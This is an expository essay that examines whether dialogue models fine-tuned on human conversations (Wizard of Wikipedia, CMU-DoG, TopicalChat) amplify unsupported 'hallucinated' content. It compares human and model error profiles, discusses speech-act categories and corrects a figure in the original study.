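# Do dialogue models amplify the types of hallucination in their training data?

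## Grounded dialogue and the categories of unsupported content

Grounded dialogue is conversation in which each reply should be based on a supplied piece of text, called the knowledge snippet. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word) writes fluently whether or not its replies are supported. Researchers therefore give it a snippet, such as a passage from Wikipedia, which is meant to keep its replies to information that can be checked. The replies often still include content that the snippet does not support, which researchers call hallucination.

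Models usually learn this kind of conversation from examples of people conversing, but people also offer opinions, tell stories about themselves and add facts they happen to know. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, examined three widely used collections of human conversations and found unsupported content in more than 60% of the replies. They then examined models trained on those conversations and concluded that the models "not only hallucinate but even amplify hallucinations". Testing that conclusion requires careful definitions, because a model can amplify hallucination in more than one way.

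### The task

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin et al., 2021) defines the task formally. At turn n, the model receives the conversation so far, H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁), and some knowledge, K = (k₁, …, kⱼ). It must produce a reply that is coherent with H and supported by a non-empty part of K. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo et al., 2022), which presents a corrected version of one of the three datasets, defines support as logical entailment. A reply u is faithful if K has a non-empty subset Γ such that Γ ⊨ u, meaning that u is true whenever everything in Γ is true.

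Coherence and support are separate properties of a reply. A reply may restate the snippet perfectly but ignore what the other person just asked, or it may answer the question well without support from the snippet. In ordinary question answering, the user wants a fact that the text usually contains. Unsupported answers arise easily in open conversation because the previous turn may be a stray remark or a question about the speaker's own life, which an encyclopedia can't answer.

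### How people wrote the conversations

In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired crowd workers, with one playing a curious learner (the apprentice) and the other an expert (the wizard). Before each reply, the wizard saw passages that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia, with about 61 candidate sentences per turn. The wizard clicked on the sentence most relevant to the planned reply or, 6.2% of the time, on "no sentence used". The researchers told wizards not to parrot the sentence and to present knowledge in a fun and engaging way. They took their 1,365 topics from an earlier set of invented personal profiles, with lines such as "I recently got a cat".

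The snippet for a Wizard of Wikipedia reply is the one sentence the wizard selected, about 27 words long. A wizard who drew on two of the sentences on the screen could still select only one, so material from the other would later look unsupported.

CMU-DoG is a set of conversations about 30 films. Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018), in *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*, divided the Wikipedia article on each film into four sections, one of basic information and three describing key scenes, and revealed a new section after every few turns. In 2,128 conversations, only one worker had the document and tried to persuade the other to watch the film or not to. In the other 1,984, both workers had it. Zhou and colleagues forbade workers with the document from using personal knowledge that was not in it, which is closer to the grounded ideal than any instruction given to wizards. Yet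 they also asked workers in the second group to imagine that they had just watched the film and to show whether they liked it, an opinion that no plot summary can support.

*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2019) did not assign fixed roles. Both partners received reading sets built from Washington Post articles, the opening sections of Wikipedia entries and "fun facts" from Reddit. Some pairs received identical sets, and others received different ones so that each partner had something to teach the other. Conversations ran for at least 20 turns. After each message, the worker who wrote it marked where its content came from, and one option was "Personal Knowledge".

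| Dataset | Conversations | Utterances | Subject matter | Snippet length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 22,311 | 201,999 | 1,365 topics | about 27 words |
| CMU-DoG | 4,112 | about 130,000 | 30 films | about 215 words |
| TopicalChat | 11,319 | 248,014 | 300 entities in 8 fields | about 300 words |

The TopicalChat totals come from *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022), a paper on a competition for dialogue systems, and match the sum of the splits that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues list. Counts of the TopicalChat replies available for training differ. Dziri and colleagues give 292,215 in the 2022 study, while the 2021 paper on attribution gives 134,572, and the original training split has only 198,306 utterances. Different preprocessing presumably explains some of the discrepancy. For Wizard of Wikipedia, both papers give 82,722 training replies, after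 removing turns in which the wizard selected no sentence.

In all three projects, a worker could follow the instructions and still write something the snippet did not support. The collectors wanted lively conversation that made use of a text. The stricter requirement that the text support everything in the reply came later.

### From human replies to a model's replies

Researchers turn a general language model into a grounded one by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on the new conversations. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on inputs that joined the snippet with up to three previous utterances. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of the reference response, the reply the human wrote at that point, more probable. It does this whether the response sticks to the snippet or includes unrelated content,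 such as a remark about the writer's holiday.

The trained model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a separate rule, the decoding strategy, picks one. The simplest rule, which *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls ancestral sampling, draws a word at random according to those probabilities. This can derail a sentence, because the many individually improbable words have a substantial combined probability of being drawn. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy. It keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws from the set.

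If five candidate words have probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, nucleus sampling keeps the first four at p = 0.9 but only the first two at p = 0.6, rescaling their probabilities to roughly 0.62 and 0.38. Dziri and colleagues used 0.6. Holtzman and colleagues describe values from 0.9 up to 1 as the usual range and warn that very low values make sampling behave like always choosing the most probable word. A model that had learned the human conversations perfectly would, under ancestral sampling, produce each type of reply as often as people do. At p = 0.6 its proportions may differ, because nucleus sampling discards less probable words at every step. The study's measurements therefore reflect both the model and the decoding rule.

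### Unsupported does not mean false

Dziri and colleagues call a reply hallucinated when the snippet alone cannot fully verify it, "even if it is true in the real world". They also count opinions, feelings and personal experiences as hallucinated unless these can be traced to the snippet.

One of their examples comes from a CMU-DoG conversation about *The Social Network*. The snippet describes how Mark Zuckerberg built a campus website at Harvard and attracted the attention of the Winklevoss twins. The human reply adds that Justin Timberlake is in the film. This is true, but the snippet does not mention him. Dziri and colleagues contrast this with a model's reply from their 2021 work claiming that Ringo Starr created Pokémon and George Carlin directed it. According to that conversation's snippet, the two men narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*. Both replies count as hallucinations because their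 snippets do not support them, even though the first is harmless.

Under this definition, a supported reply can also be false. The CMU-DoG document for *Inception* dates the film to 2009, although it came out in 2010, so a reply that repeated the document's date would count as supported.

To separate harmful cases from harmless ones, the 2021 team ran a pilot in which they asked annotators to distinguish relevant but unsupported statements from contradictions of the snippet and from off-topic remarks. The team merged the three categories because the boundaries proved too hard to define and annotate. A high hallucination rate in this literature therefore measures departure from the snippet and should not be read as a rate of misinformation.

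### Sorting replies by support

The 2021 paper used three classes: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. The 2022 study expanded these to five. It split unsupported replies into full and partial hallucinations, and gave supported replies that fail as conversation their own class. Dziri and colleagues print these examples, which are all human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia.

| Category | Snippet | Reply |
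|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Dragons are legendary creatures in the myths of many cultures | The speaker is unsure where dragons originated, but knows they feature in myths of many cultures |
| Full hallucination | Time-travel stories often involve changing history | The speaker's favorite version of time travel is in a *Harry Potter* story |
| Partial hallucination | Love encompasses a variety of emotional and mental states | The speaker agrees that romance has been portrayed as impossible actions, then adds that love consists of various states |
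| Generic | Hard rock began in the mid-1960s | "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
| Uncooperative | Marketing serves to create, keep and satisfy the customer | Asked "What do you do?" by someone who cannot find a job, the speaker restates the snippet |

Crowd annotators reached these labels by answering a short series of questions. They first decided whether the reply contained anything the snippet did not support. If it did, the reply was a partial hallucination when it also contained something the snippet supported, and a full hallucination otherwise. If nothing was unsupported, they decided whether the reply was faithful or merely generic, and whether a faithful reply cooperated with the other speaker. Uncooperative replies therefore count as supported, so a model that copied out the snippet at every turn would have no hallucinations, despite being a very poor conversation partner.

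### Sorting replies by what the speaker is doing

The support categories don't identify what kind of content is unsupported, so Dziri and colleagues borrowed a scheme from psychology. Stiles's Verbal Response Modes, set out in *Describing Talk* (1992), classify speech acts, the things people do by speaking. He developed them from work on psychotherapy sessions. They rest on three either-or questions about an utterance: whether it concerns the speaker's experience or the other person's, whether the speaker has to presume to know the other's experience, and whether it takes the speaker's own viewpoint or one shared with the other person.

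Three binary choices give eight modes. Dziri and colleagues used six of them, leaving out Interpretation (explaining or judging the other person) and Reflection (putting the other person's experience into words), which matter more in therapy than in casual conversation. The examples below are theirs.

| Speech act | Whose experience | Presumes to know the other's | Viewpoint | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
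| Disclosure | speaker's | no | speaker's | "I think science fiction is an amazing genre." |
| Edification | speaker's | no | shared | "Recycling includes items like metal and plastic." |
| Advisement | speaker's | yes | speaker's | "You should be patient and persistent to succeed." |
| Confirmation | speaker's | yes | shared | "I agree that love encompasses a variety of different emotional and mental states." |
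| Question | other's | no | speaker's | "What is your favorite song?" |
| Acknowledgment | other's | no | shared | "Mmm. OK" |

The discussion below relies mostly on Disclosure and Edification. Both report something from the speaker's point of view, and they differ only in who can check the report. Only the speaker can judge whether a Disclosure is sincere, whereas anyone can in principle check whether an Edification is true. For Stiles, a false Edification is still an Edification. Neither category determines whether a reply has support. For example, Dziri and colleagues label the reply about dragons in the previous table an entailed Disclosure.

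Dziri and colleagues loosened Stiles's scheme in one respect, by labeling the whole reply and allowing it several acts. Stiles began by coding whole speeches but shrank the unit to roughly a clause because larger units often needed two codes at once.

An exchange about surfing in Dziri and colleagues' *FaithDial* illustrates both schemes. The apprentice would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The snippet defines surfing as a water sport in which the rider travels on the forward or deep face of a moving wave, usually toward the shore. The wizard replies, "I absolutely love to surf", calls riding on the forward face of a moving wave exhilarating, and asks if there are many sharks nearby.

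The snippet doesn't mention a love of surfing or exhilaration, so the reply contains unsupported content. The snippet does mention the forward face of a moving wave, so the hallucination is partial. The wizard reports a personal feeling from a personal viewpoint, and the printed speech-act label is Disclosure. Stiles coded each clause separately and would have added a Question label for the clause about sharks.

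The wizard's next reply is harder to classify. According to the new snippet, suitable waves occur primarily in the ocean, but also in lakes and rivers. The wizard mentions a hidden cove nearby with great waves and adds that such waves are found primarily in the Pacific Ocean. The printed labels are hallucination, with Disclosure and Edification. Another annotator might have given credit for "primarily" and "ocean" and called the hallucination partial, but none would have called the reply supported. Full and partial hallucination are harder to tell apart from each other than from the other categories, so a measured change in one of them alone deserves more suspicion than a change in their sum.

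### What it means to amplify

An error profile is the set of shares that the categories take up in a collection of replies. Write p(c) for the percentage of human replies in category c (no relation to the nucleus threshold) and q(c) for the percentage of a model's replies in the same category. The amplification of c is

A(c) = q(c) − p(c),

in percentage points. A positive value means that the model produces the category more often than people do, and a negative value means less often. Since the five support categories cover every reply exactly once, both profiles sum to 100 and the five values of A sum to zero. Whatever a model gains in one category it loses elsewhere.

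The total amount of hallucination is the sum of the full and partial shares, and its amplification is A(full) + A(partial). The mix is the fraction of hallucinated replies that are full. A model may copy the human profile, raise the total, or change the mix. The last two can happen separately or together, and they can go in opposite directions, as these invented profiles show.

| | Human replies | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
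|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hallucination | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Partial hallucination | 30 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Entailment | 25 | 25 | 12 | 25 | 20 |
| Uncooperative | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Generic | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Total hallucination | 60 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Full, as a percentage of total hallucination | 50 | 50 | 50 | 83 | 80 |
| A(full) | – | 0 | +10 | +20 | +10 |
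| A(total) | – | 0 | +20 | 0 | −10 |

Model 1 copies. Model 2 hallucinates more than people do, in the same proportions. Model 3 hallucinates exactly as often as people do, but its hallucinations rarely include anything from the snippet. Model 4 hallucinates less often than people, but when it does, it usually uses nothing from the snippet. It also gives four times as many uncooperative replies. Models 2 and 4 both amplify full hallucination by 10 points, although Model 2 increases hallucination overall and Model 4 reduces it. Anyone claiming that a model amplifies hallucination therefore needs to specify which row they mean.

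The formula compares shares over many replies, not individual replies, so Model 1 could match the human profile perfectly while hallucinating at quite different points from the people it learned from.

Speech acts allow the same comparison, except that their shares need not sum to 100 because one reply may contain several acts. The overall hallucination rate can again stay the same while the kinds of hallucination change. If a model replaced claims to love surfing with invented facts about waves, its hallucination rate might not change, but a person trying to learn about surfing would be worse off.

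## Unsupported content in the human training responses

To tell whether models amplify hallucination, we first need to know how often people hallucinate in this sense. Dziri and colleagues measured this in two rounds. In the first, two linguistics students labeled 200 randomly chosen training replies from each of the three datasets. They trained by discussing the task with the research team and writing out their reasons for 50 labels.

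In the second round, crowdworkers labeled 4,000 more training replies, all from Wizard of Wikipedia because its much shorter snippets are quicker to check. Applicants had to pass a 14-question test and then a pilot, after which the team dismissed anyone whose work was poor. Four workers remained, and the team inspected their labels daily.

The crowdworkers answered the questions outlined earlier, starting with whether the reply contained anything unsupported. They saw an on-screen note that a reply on the same topic as the snippet might still contain extra information. If they answered yes, they also chose the type of unsupported content from six options: a personal experience, an opinion, a feeling, an unsupported fact, advice, or an acknowledgment of what the other speaker had said.

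Dziri and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

| Annotators | Dataset | Support category | Speech act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguists | Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Linguists | CMU-DoG | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linguists | TopicalChat | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Crowdworkers | Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.61 |

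The crowdworkers' agreement scores come from a separate exercise in which three workers judged each of 500 replies. Both groups' scores are respectable, but they measure agreement only within each group, so one group could still have been stricter than the other.

### The human error profiles

The linguists' labels give the following percentages. The generic shares appear in Dziri and colleagues' *FaithDial*, which reprints the rest of the breakdown.

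| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hallucination | 19.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 |
| Partial hallucination | 42.3 | 5.1 | 17.1 |
| **Total hallucination** | **62.0** | **66.5** | **63.9** |
| Entailment | 24.1 | 16.2 | 22.9 |
| Uncooperative | 8.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Generic | 5.3 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Full, as a percentage of total hallucination | 32 | 92 | 73 |

The three totals are very close. A sample of 200 replies has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at these rates, so there is no good evidence that people hallucinated more in one dataset than in another. The percentages for the smallest categories are also unreliable, since TopicalChat's 0.5% for uncooperative replies is just one reply.

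Partial hallucination makes up 42.3% of the replies in Wizard of Wikipedia but 5.1% in CMU-DoG, a gap far too large to be chance. Most wizards who went beyond the snippet also used some of it, whereas most CMU-DoG workers who wrote something unsupported used none of it. Wizard of Wikipedia therefore gives a model many examples of people working a snippet into a reply, even among the hallucinated replies, while CMU-DoG gives it few.

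### Why the figure for Wizard of Wikipedia varies

Researchers have checked Wizard of Wikipedia more than the other two datasets. Linguists and crowdworkers examined its replies for the 2022 study, and the *FaithDial* crowdworkers labeled its replies before rewriting them. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) reports that annotators judged only 15.6% of 200 of its human replies to be fully supported.

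| Audit | Replies | Annotators | Which replies | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziri and colleagues, first round | 200 | two linguists | random training replies | 62.0% |
| Dziri and colleagues, second round | 4,000 | four crowdworkers | random training replies | 74.4% |
| Dziri and colleagues, *FaithDial* | about 25,000 | ten crowdworkers | conversations that the apprentice opened | 71.4% |
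| Rashkin and colleagues | 200 | nine full-time annotators | test replies to messages containing a question mark | 84.4% |

Given sampling error, the linguists' true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 69%. That range includes values below 60% but does not reach the crowdworkers' 74.4%. Since both rounds used random training replies, the most likely explanation for most of the gap is that the crowdworkers were stricter. The warning on their screen may have contributed.

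Crowdworkers aren't always stricter than experts. When Rashkin and colleagues compared their trained annotators with two experts on question answering and news summaries, the experts were more critical. So the gap in Wizard of Wikipedia probably reflects how these particular crowdworkers and experts understood the task, and it would be a mistake to treat either figure as the true rate.

The *FaithDial* figure comes from a much larger sample. Dziri and colleagues call it an audit of the entire dataset, but it covers 5,649 of the 22,311 conversations, all of them opened by the apprentice. *FaithDial* and the paper that reports the 4,000-reply round both give kappas of exactly 0.75 and 0.61, from 500 replies with three workers each, which suggests that they share some annotation work. The two figures, 71.4% and 74.4%, are therefore less independent than they look, and their agreement is only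 modest confirmation.

Rashkin and colleagues asked annotators only whether the source supported all of the information in a reply. There was no separate category for generic replies, so a vague answer could count as a failure. They also chose only replies that followed a question, hoping to avoid chit-chat, but this seems to have had the opposite effect. In one of their examples, an apprentice who was born and raised in Kentucky asks if the wizard has ever been there. According to the snippet, Kentucky is in the east south-central region of the United States. The wizard answers that their parents are from Kentucky and that they have visited a few times, and mentions the region by name.

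In all four audits, most human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia contained something the snippet does not support. The larger samples are the better evidence for this. But only the linguists' figures allow a comparison among the three datasets, and the same two linguists later labeled the models' replies, so their figures are the baseline for amplification. A higher baseline would leave less room for amplification.

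### What people added

Dziri and colleagues found that disclosure was the most common speech act among the hallucinations in every dataset, accounting for 50.9% in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. Edification was also common in hallucinated replies, where people added facts of their own, true or false. Other hallucinated replies acknowledged unsupported claims or asked irrelevant questions. By contrast, more than 70% of supported replies contained edification.

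A Wizard of Wikipedia conversation about science fiction shows how easily the two kinds of content combine. According to the snippet, the genre often explores the potential consequences of scientific innovation. The wizard reuses that phrase, recommends the television series *Fringe* to anyone interested in the negative consequences, and calls it "Incredibly well written". The snippet supports neither the recommendation nor the praise, though the apprentice probably wouldn't object to either.

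The TopicalChat example has even less to do with its source. The worker had a set of facts about Google, including the computing power behind a single search and the goats that keep the lawns around its headquarters short. In the reply, the speaker calls Google's services good but dislikes how intrusive they can be. The reply is sensible, but none of it comes from the facts provided.

Some content counted as unsupported may have come from text the worker had read. In the CMU-DoG reply that mentions Justin Timberlake, the worker first says that *The Social Network* portrays the founding of Facebook and the resulting lawsuits, but the attached snippet covers only one scene. The first section of every CMU-DoG document introduced the film and listed its main cast, and workers saw it before any of the scenes, so the worker may well have been remembering that section.

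In a conversation about *Inception* that Zhou and colleagues print in full, the worker with the document names the director and the year of release while the two are on the second section, although both facts appear only in the first. An annotator who saw just the current section would have to mark them as unsupported. The 61.4% of CMU-DoG responses marked as full hallucination may therefore not all be opinion and invention, though it is unknown how many contain facts from earlier sections.

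### How the collection rules led to these replies

The three projects gave people reasons to go beyond the snippet and didn't pay them to stay within it. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one of these reasons was the choice of topics. Dinan and colleagues offered each pair two or three topics from the same invented personal profile, so conversations began with somebody's hobbies, food or pets. They noticed at the time that both speakers offered "a mixture of facts and personal feelings".

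In one sample conversation about lifeguards, the apprentice, who is a lifeguard, asks how the wizard came to know so much about the subject, a question no Wikipedia passage could answer. The wizard replies that they have spent time around beaches, have always admired lifeguards and are not a very strong swimmer.

For *FaithDial*, Dziri and colleagues had a linguist review 400 edited replies from 45 conversations, and 48% of the conversations contained a question that the wizard could not answer from the snippet. When editors had to replace the wizard's answer with an admission of ignorance, the cause was a factual question about the topic in 50% of cases, a personal question in 30% and an opinion in 20%. The original wizards had not been told to admit ignorance. They could ignore the question, which would have been rude, or answer it from memory or imagination.

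The rules also help explain the different mixes. A wizard chose a sentence immediately before writing, and the 2022 study left out turns in which the wizard chose none, so most of the remaining replies probably used at least part of a snippet. In CMU-DoG, one section stayed current for several turns, and Zhou and colleagues encouraged workers to discuss it but didn't require it. Messages there also averaged about 11 words, against about 20 in TopicalChat, so a worker who said that a film was great had little room to add something from the plot summary.

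CMU-DoG's ban on outside knowledge evidently did not stop workers from expressing feelings. In the *Inception* conversation, the worker with the document mentions having loved the *Dark Knight* films. In about half of the conversations, only one partner had the document. If the audit's sample included replies from the other partner, those replies could match the snippet only by chance or by repeating what the first partner had just said.

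For TopicalChat, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues asked participants to rate each of their partner's messages on a five-point scale, and paid bonuses for conversations of exceptionally high quality. They also took 150 human replies, matched each to the sentence in the reading set with the most similar wording, and asked people to rate from 0 to 3 how effectively the reply used that sentence. The average was 1.92, even though choosing the closest match favored a high score.

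### Is disclosure an error?

CMU-DoG's workers were following instructions when they gave opinions about the films they discussed. Dziri and colleagues accept that sharing thoughts and feelings is natural in conversation, but they object that it often means ignoring the snippet. A critic could answer that a dataset of natural conversation should include such opinions, and that "hallucination" is a strange word for a speaker's statement that they like science fiction.

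Research on these datasets gives that critic some support. When Dinan and colleagues asked people how much they had liked talking to their partner, human partners averaged 4.13 out of 5 on familiar topics and the best model averaged 3.43. Yet the humans' wording overlapped less with the Wikipedia article than any of the models' did. This shows that staying close to the text is not what people most enjoy in a partner, but it doesn't show that opinions made the humans likable, because humans are better at conversation in many other ways.

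Dziri and colleagues created the generic category in 2021 because they thought ordinary acknowledgments should not be considered as undesirable as misleading claims. One could cite this as a precedent for making allowances for harmless opinions. Rashkin and colleagues concede that strict attribution can conflict with the aims of a system built for chit-chat. They leave open how to evaluate a system that mixes information with entertainment, and whether anyone should build one.

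Dinan and colleagues, however, collected the conversations so that a model could eventually take the wizard's place. A person who says "I absolutely love to surf" may be telling the truth about their life, but a model that learns to produce the same sentence has never surfed. In *FaithDial*, Dziri and colleagues therefore define the wizard as a bot that relies exclusively on the snippet, and the edited answer to the surfing question says that a virtual bot cannot surf. The rule still allows opinions that the snippet supports, and the edited replies include many of them.

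In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) showed crowdworkers short exchanges from nine sources, about 100 from each, and asked whether a machine could truthfully give the second speaker's response. Some raters imagined a futuristic humanoid robot and others a chatbot from 2027. Raters judged about 14% of the wizards' turns in Wizard of Wikipedia impossible for a machine, compared with about half of the sentences from the kind of invented profile that had supplied its topics. The most common intelligible reason for a low rating was that machines cannot have feelings or preferences.

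That 14% is far below any estimate of hallucination in Wizard of Wikipedia. If the published share of disclosure applies to full and partial hallucinations together, roughly 32% of the replies in the linguists' sample were unsupported and contained disclosure. The two figures come from different samples and questions, and Gros and colleagues counted borderline ratings as possible. Still, many people seem willing to let a machine say that a genre is interesting but would object if it claimed to have parents in Kentucky. The case for calling disclosure an error is strong for invented experiences and weaker for mild opinions, but the speech-act scheme labels both as disclosure.

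Excusing every reply that contains a disclosure would lower the human rates a great deal, but not close to zero. On the same reading of the published shares, unsupported replies without any disclosure make up about 30% of the sample in Wizard of Wikipedia, 29% in CMU-DoG and 25% in TopicalChat. Some of the excused replies would also contain unsupported facts, like the wizard's reply in which a remark about a hidden cove led to a claim about the Pacific.

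## Human annotators compare model responses with human ones

After auditing the human replies, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned models on each of the three datasets and had the same two linguists label the models' replies. GPT-2 and DoHA were trained only to reproduce the human replies, so they give the most direct test of whether training on unsupported content makes a model produce more of it. A third model, which uses control codes to steer its replies toward the snippet, hallucinated less than either but was often uncooperative.

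The linguists labeled each model's replies to 200 test examples per dataset, chosen at random from conversations that the researchers had kept out of the training data. They used the same support categories and speech acts as they had for the human replies. Every model generated its replies with nucleus sampling at p = 0.6.

### How GPT-2 and DoHA use the snippet

GPT-2 takes in the snippet and the conversation as one continuous string, and its structure gives the snippet no special role. It has to learn from the examples whether the snippet matters more than the last thing the other speaker said. Training on one graphics processor took an hour and a half for Wizard of Wikipedia and three hours for each of the other datasets. Dziri and colleagues stopped training after seven or eight passes through the data and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set.

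DoHA (Document Headed Attention) treats the snippet separately. Prabhumoye, Hashimoto and colleagues built it from the language model BART in *Focused Attention Improves Document-Grounded Generation* (2021). BART's encoder turns the input text into vectors (lists of numbers), and its decoder writes the output word by word. At each word, a mechanism called attention lets the decoder give some parts of the input more weight than others.

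The obvious way to use BART for grounded dialogue is to join the conversation c and the document d and let one attention mechanism handle both. Prabhumoye and colleagues thought that this blurred the distinction between them, so DoHA encodes the input twice:

h_c = Encoder(c)

h_d = Encoder([c; d])

The second encoding includes the conversation so that the document's vectors can reflect what the speakers are discussing. Each decoder layer attends first to the words already written, then to h_c, and then to h_d, using a separate set of parameters for the last step. Those parameters start as copies of the ones for the conversation, and the two sets can diverge during training.

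This gives DoHA better access to the snippet, but its training objective doesn't specifically penalize going beyond it. Like GPT-2, DoHA is trained to make the human reply x more probable, by minimizing −log p(x | c, d), whether or not x uses the document. *Improving trust in conversational models through user feedback and knowledge grounding*, a set of slides by Reddy (2022), a co-author of the amplification study, lists DoHA among models that address hallucination and calls GPT-2 a general-purpose language model. Prabhumoye and colleagues name hallucination as one of the problems that grounding can ease, but they designed DoHA to make more use of a document, which is a weaker aim than limiting replies to what the document says.

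In DoHA's own evaluation on CMU-DoG, annotators compared its replies with those of plain BART. They judged DoHA's more relevant to the conversation and document in 34.4% of cases and BART's in 23.3%, with no preference in the rest. When they had to pick the reply closer in meaning to the human one, they chose BART's slightly more often, 30.0% to 27.8%. Neither comparison measured whether the document supported everything in the reply.

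Dziri and colleagues used the trained version of DoHA that its creators had released for CMU-DoG. There were no trained versions for the other two datasets, so they trained their own using the published procedure.

Dziri and colleagues print replies from GPT-2 and DoHA to a Wizard of Wikipedia conversation in which the other speaker asks for an opinion about cinematography. The snippet defines cinematography as the science or art of motion-picture photography. GPT-2 says it is studying cinematography in school and has been doing photography for over 15 years, which the linguists labeled a hallucination. DoHA's reply is "I do enjoy the science and art of motion-picture photography", which they labeled partial. Both replies claim an experience that a program can't have had, but DoHA's also repeats words from the snippet.

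A response can take words from the snippet and still be unsupported by it. In a conversation about the film *Mean Girls*, the other speaker praises Rachel McAdams as Regina George. The snippet gives the director, Mark Waters, and the writer, genre and ratings, but mentions no actors. GPT-2's reply calls the film a classic, an opinion many viewers share. DoHA's reply agrees that McAdams was great and adds that "she was better than Mark Waters", which confuses the director with an actor. The linguists labeled both replies as hallucinations.

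### The error profiles side by side

The table compares the models' profiles with the human ones. The last column gives full hallucinations as a percentage of all hallucinations, and all other figures are percentages of replies. Dziri and colleagues do not report the models' percentages of generic replies, so those figures are 100 minus the sum of the other four categories.

| Dataset and source | Full | Partial | Total hallucination | Entailment | Uncooperative | Generic | Full, % of total |
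|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wizard of Wikipedia** | | | | | | | |
| Human | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 32 |
| GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 81 |
| DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 11.7 | 58 |
| **CMU-DoG** | | | | | | | |
| Human | 61.4 | 5.1 | 66.5 | 16.2 | 4.1 | 13.2 | 92 |
| GPT-2 | 75.5 | 6.0 | 81.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 93 |
| DoHA | 62.5 | 10.0 | 72.5 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 86 |
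| **TopicalChat** | | | | | | | |
| Human | 46.8 | 17.1 | 63.9 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 | 73 |
| GPT-2 | 70.5 | 8.5 | 79.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 89 |
| DoHA | 53.0 | 25.0 | 78.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 68 |

Both models hallucinated more than people did in all three datasets. On Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2's total hallucination rate was 81.2%, compared with 62.0% for the human replies. The human replies were not hallucinations 38% of the time, about twice as often as GPT-2's.

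The mix of hallucination types changed more than the total. Full hallucination rose from 19.7% of the wizards' responses to 66.0% of GPT-2's, while partial hallucination fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. In the earlier notation, A(full) is +46.3, A(partial) is −27.1 and A(total) is +19.2. GPT-2's hallucinations usually contained nothing from the snippet, unlike most of the wizards'. Its full hallucinations alone were more common than the wizards' full and partial hallucinations combined (62.0%).

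This shift is too big to be explained by annotators confusing full and partial hallucination, although they can make that mistake. The linguists would have had to mislabel about 80 of GPT-2's 200 replies as full when they were partial for its hallucinations to have the same mix as the human ones. That is unlikely, given how closely they agreed on the human replies.

On CMU-DoG, GPT-2 hallucinated more than humans did, but the share of hallucinations that were full was nearly the same, at 93% for GPT-2 and 92% for humans. On TopicalChat, GPT-2 also hallucinated more, and its share of full hallucinations was moderately higher.

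GPT-2's hallucination profiles on the three datasets are much more alike than the human profiles it learned from. Full hallucination ranges from 19.7% to 61.4% in the human replies, but only from 66.0% to 75.5% in GPT-2's. The datasets rank in the same order in both cases, so the training data still seem to matter a little. But a model that simply exaggerated the patterns in each dataset should have produced mostly partial hallucinations on Wizard of Wikipedia, and GPT-2 produced mostly full ones. "Amplify" is therefore a slightly misleading word for that dataset, because GPT-2 increased the overall amount of unsupported content but produced far fewer partial hallucinations, the most common kind in the human replies.

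DoHA's pattern is less regular. On Wizard of Wikipedia it also shifted toward full hallucination, but only about half as far as GPT-2, and on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat it shifted slightly the other way. Its share of supported replies on Wizard of Wikipedia (entailment and uncooperative together) fell by 12.9 points. About half of that loss went to generic replies instead of hallucinations, which made generic replies twice as common as they were among people.

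### A mistake in the published description

Dziri and colleagues write that GPT-2 "amplifies full hallucination by 19.2%" on Wizard of Wikipedia, 15% on CMU-DoG and 15.1% on TopicalChat, but their table shows that these are the rises in total hallucination. Full hallucination rises by 46.3, 14.1 and 23.7 points, respectively. The same wording appears in Dziri's doctoral thesis, *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models* (2023), which reprints the study. Elsewhere in the thesis, Dziri writes that GPT-2 amplifies hallucination by around 20% on Wizard of Wikipedia, which is correct for the total.

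The slip does not weaken the claim that GPT-2 hallucinates more than people. But on Wizard of Wikipedia, the true rise in full hallucination is more than twice the stated one, so the slip obscures how differently GPT-2 hallucinates. On CMU-DoG, the stated figure happens to be nearly right because almost all of the rise was in full hallucination.

The percentages in the same passage are differences in percentage points, so an increase of 19.2 points on a base of 62.0 is a relative increase of 31%. The passage also gives GPT-2's reductions in "entailment" as 17.4, 9.3 and 11.9 points, but those figures count uncooperative replies as entailment. Replies that were both supported and cooperative fell by 12.4, 10.7 and 16.4 points. The combined figure overstates the loss by 5.0 points on Wizard of Wikipedia, where GPT-2 gave fewer uncooperative replies than people did, and understates it by 4.5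 points on TopicalChat, where GPT-2 gave more.

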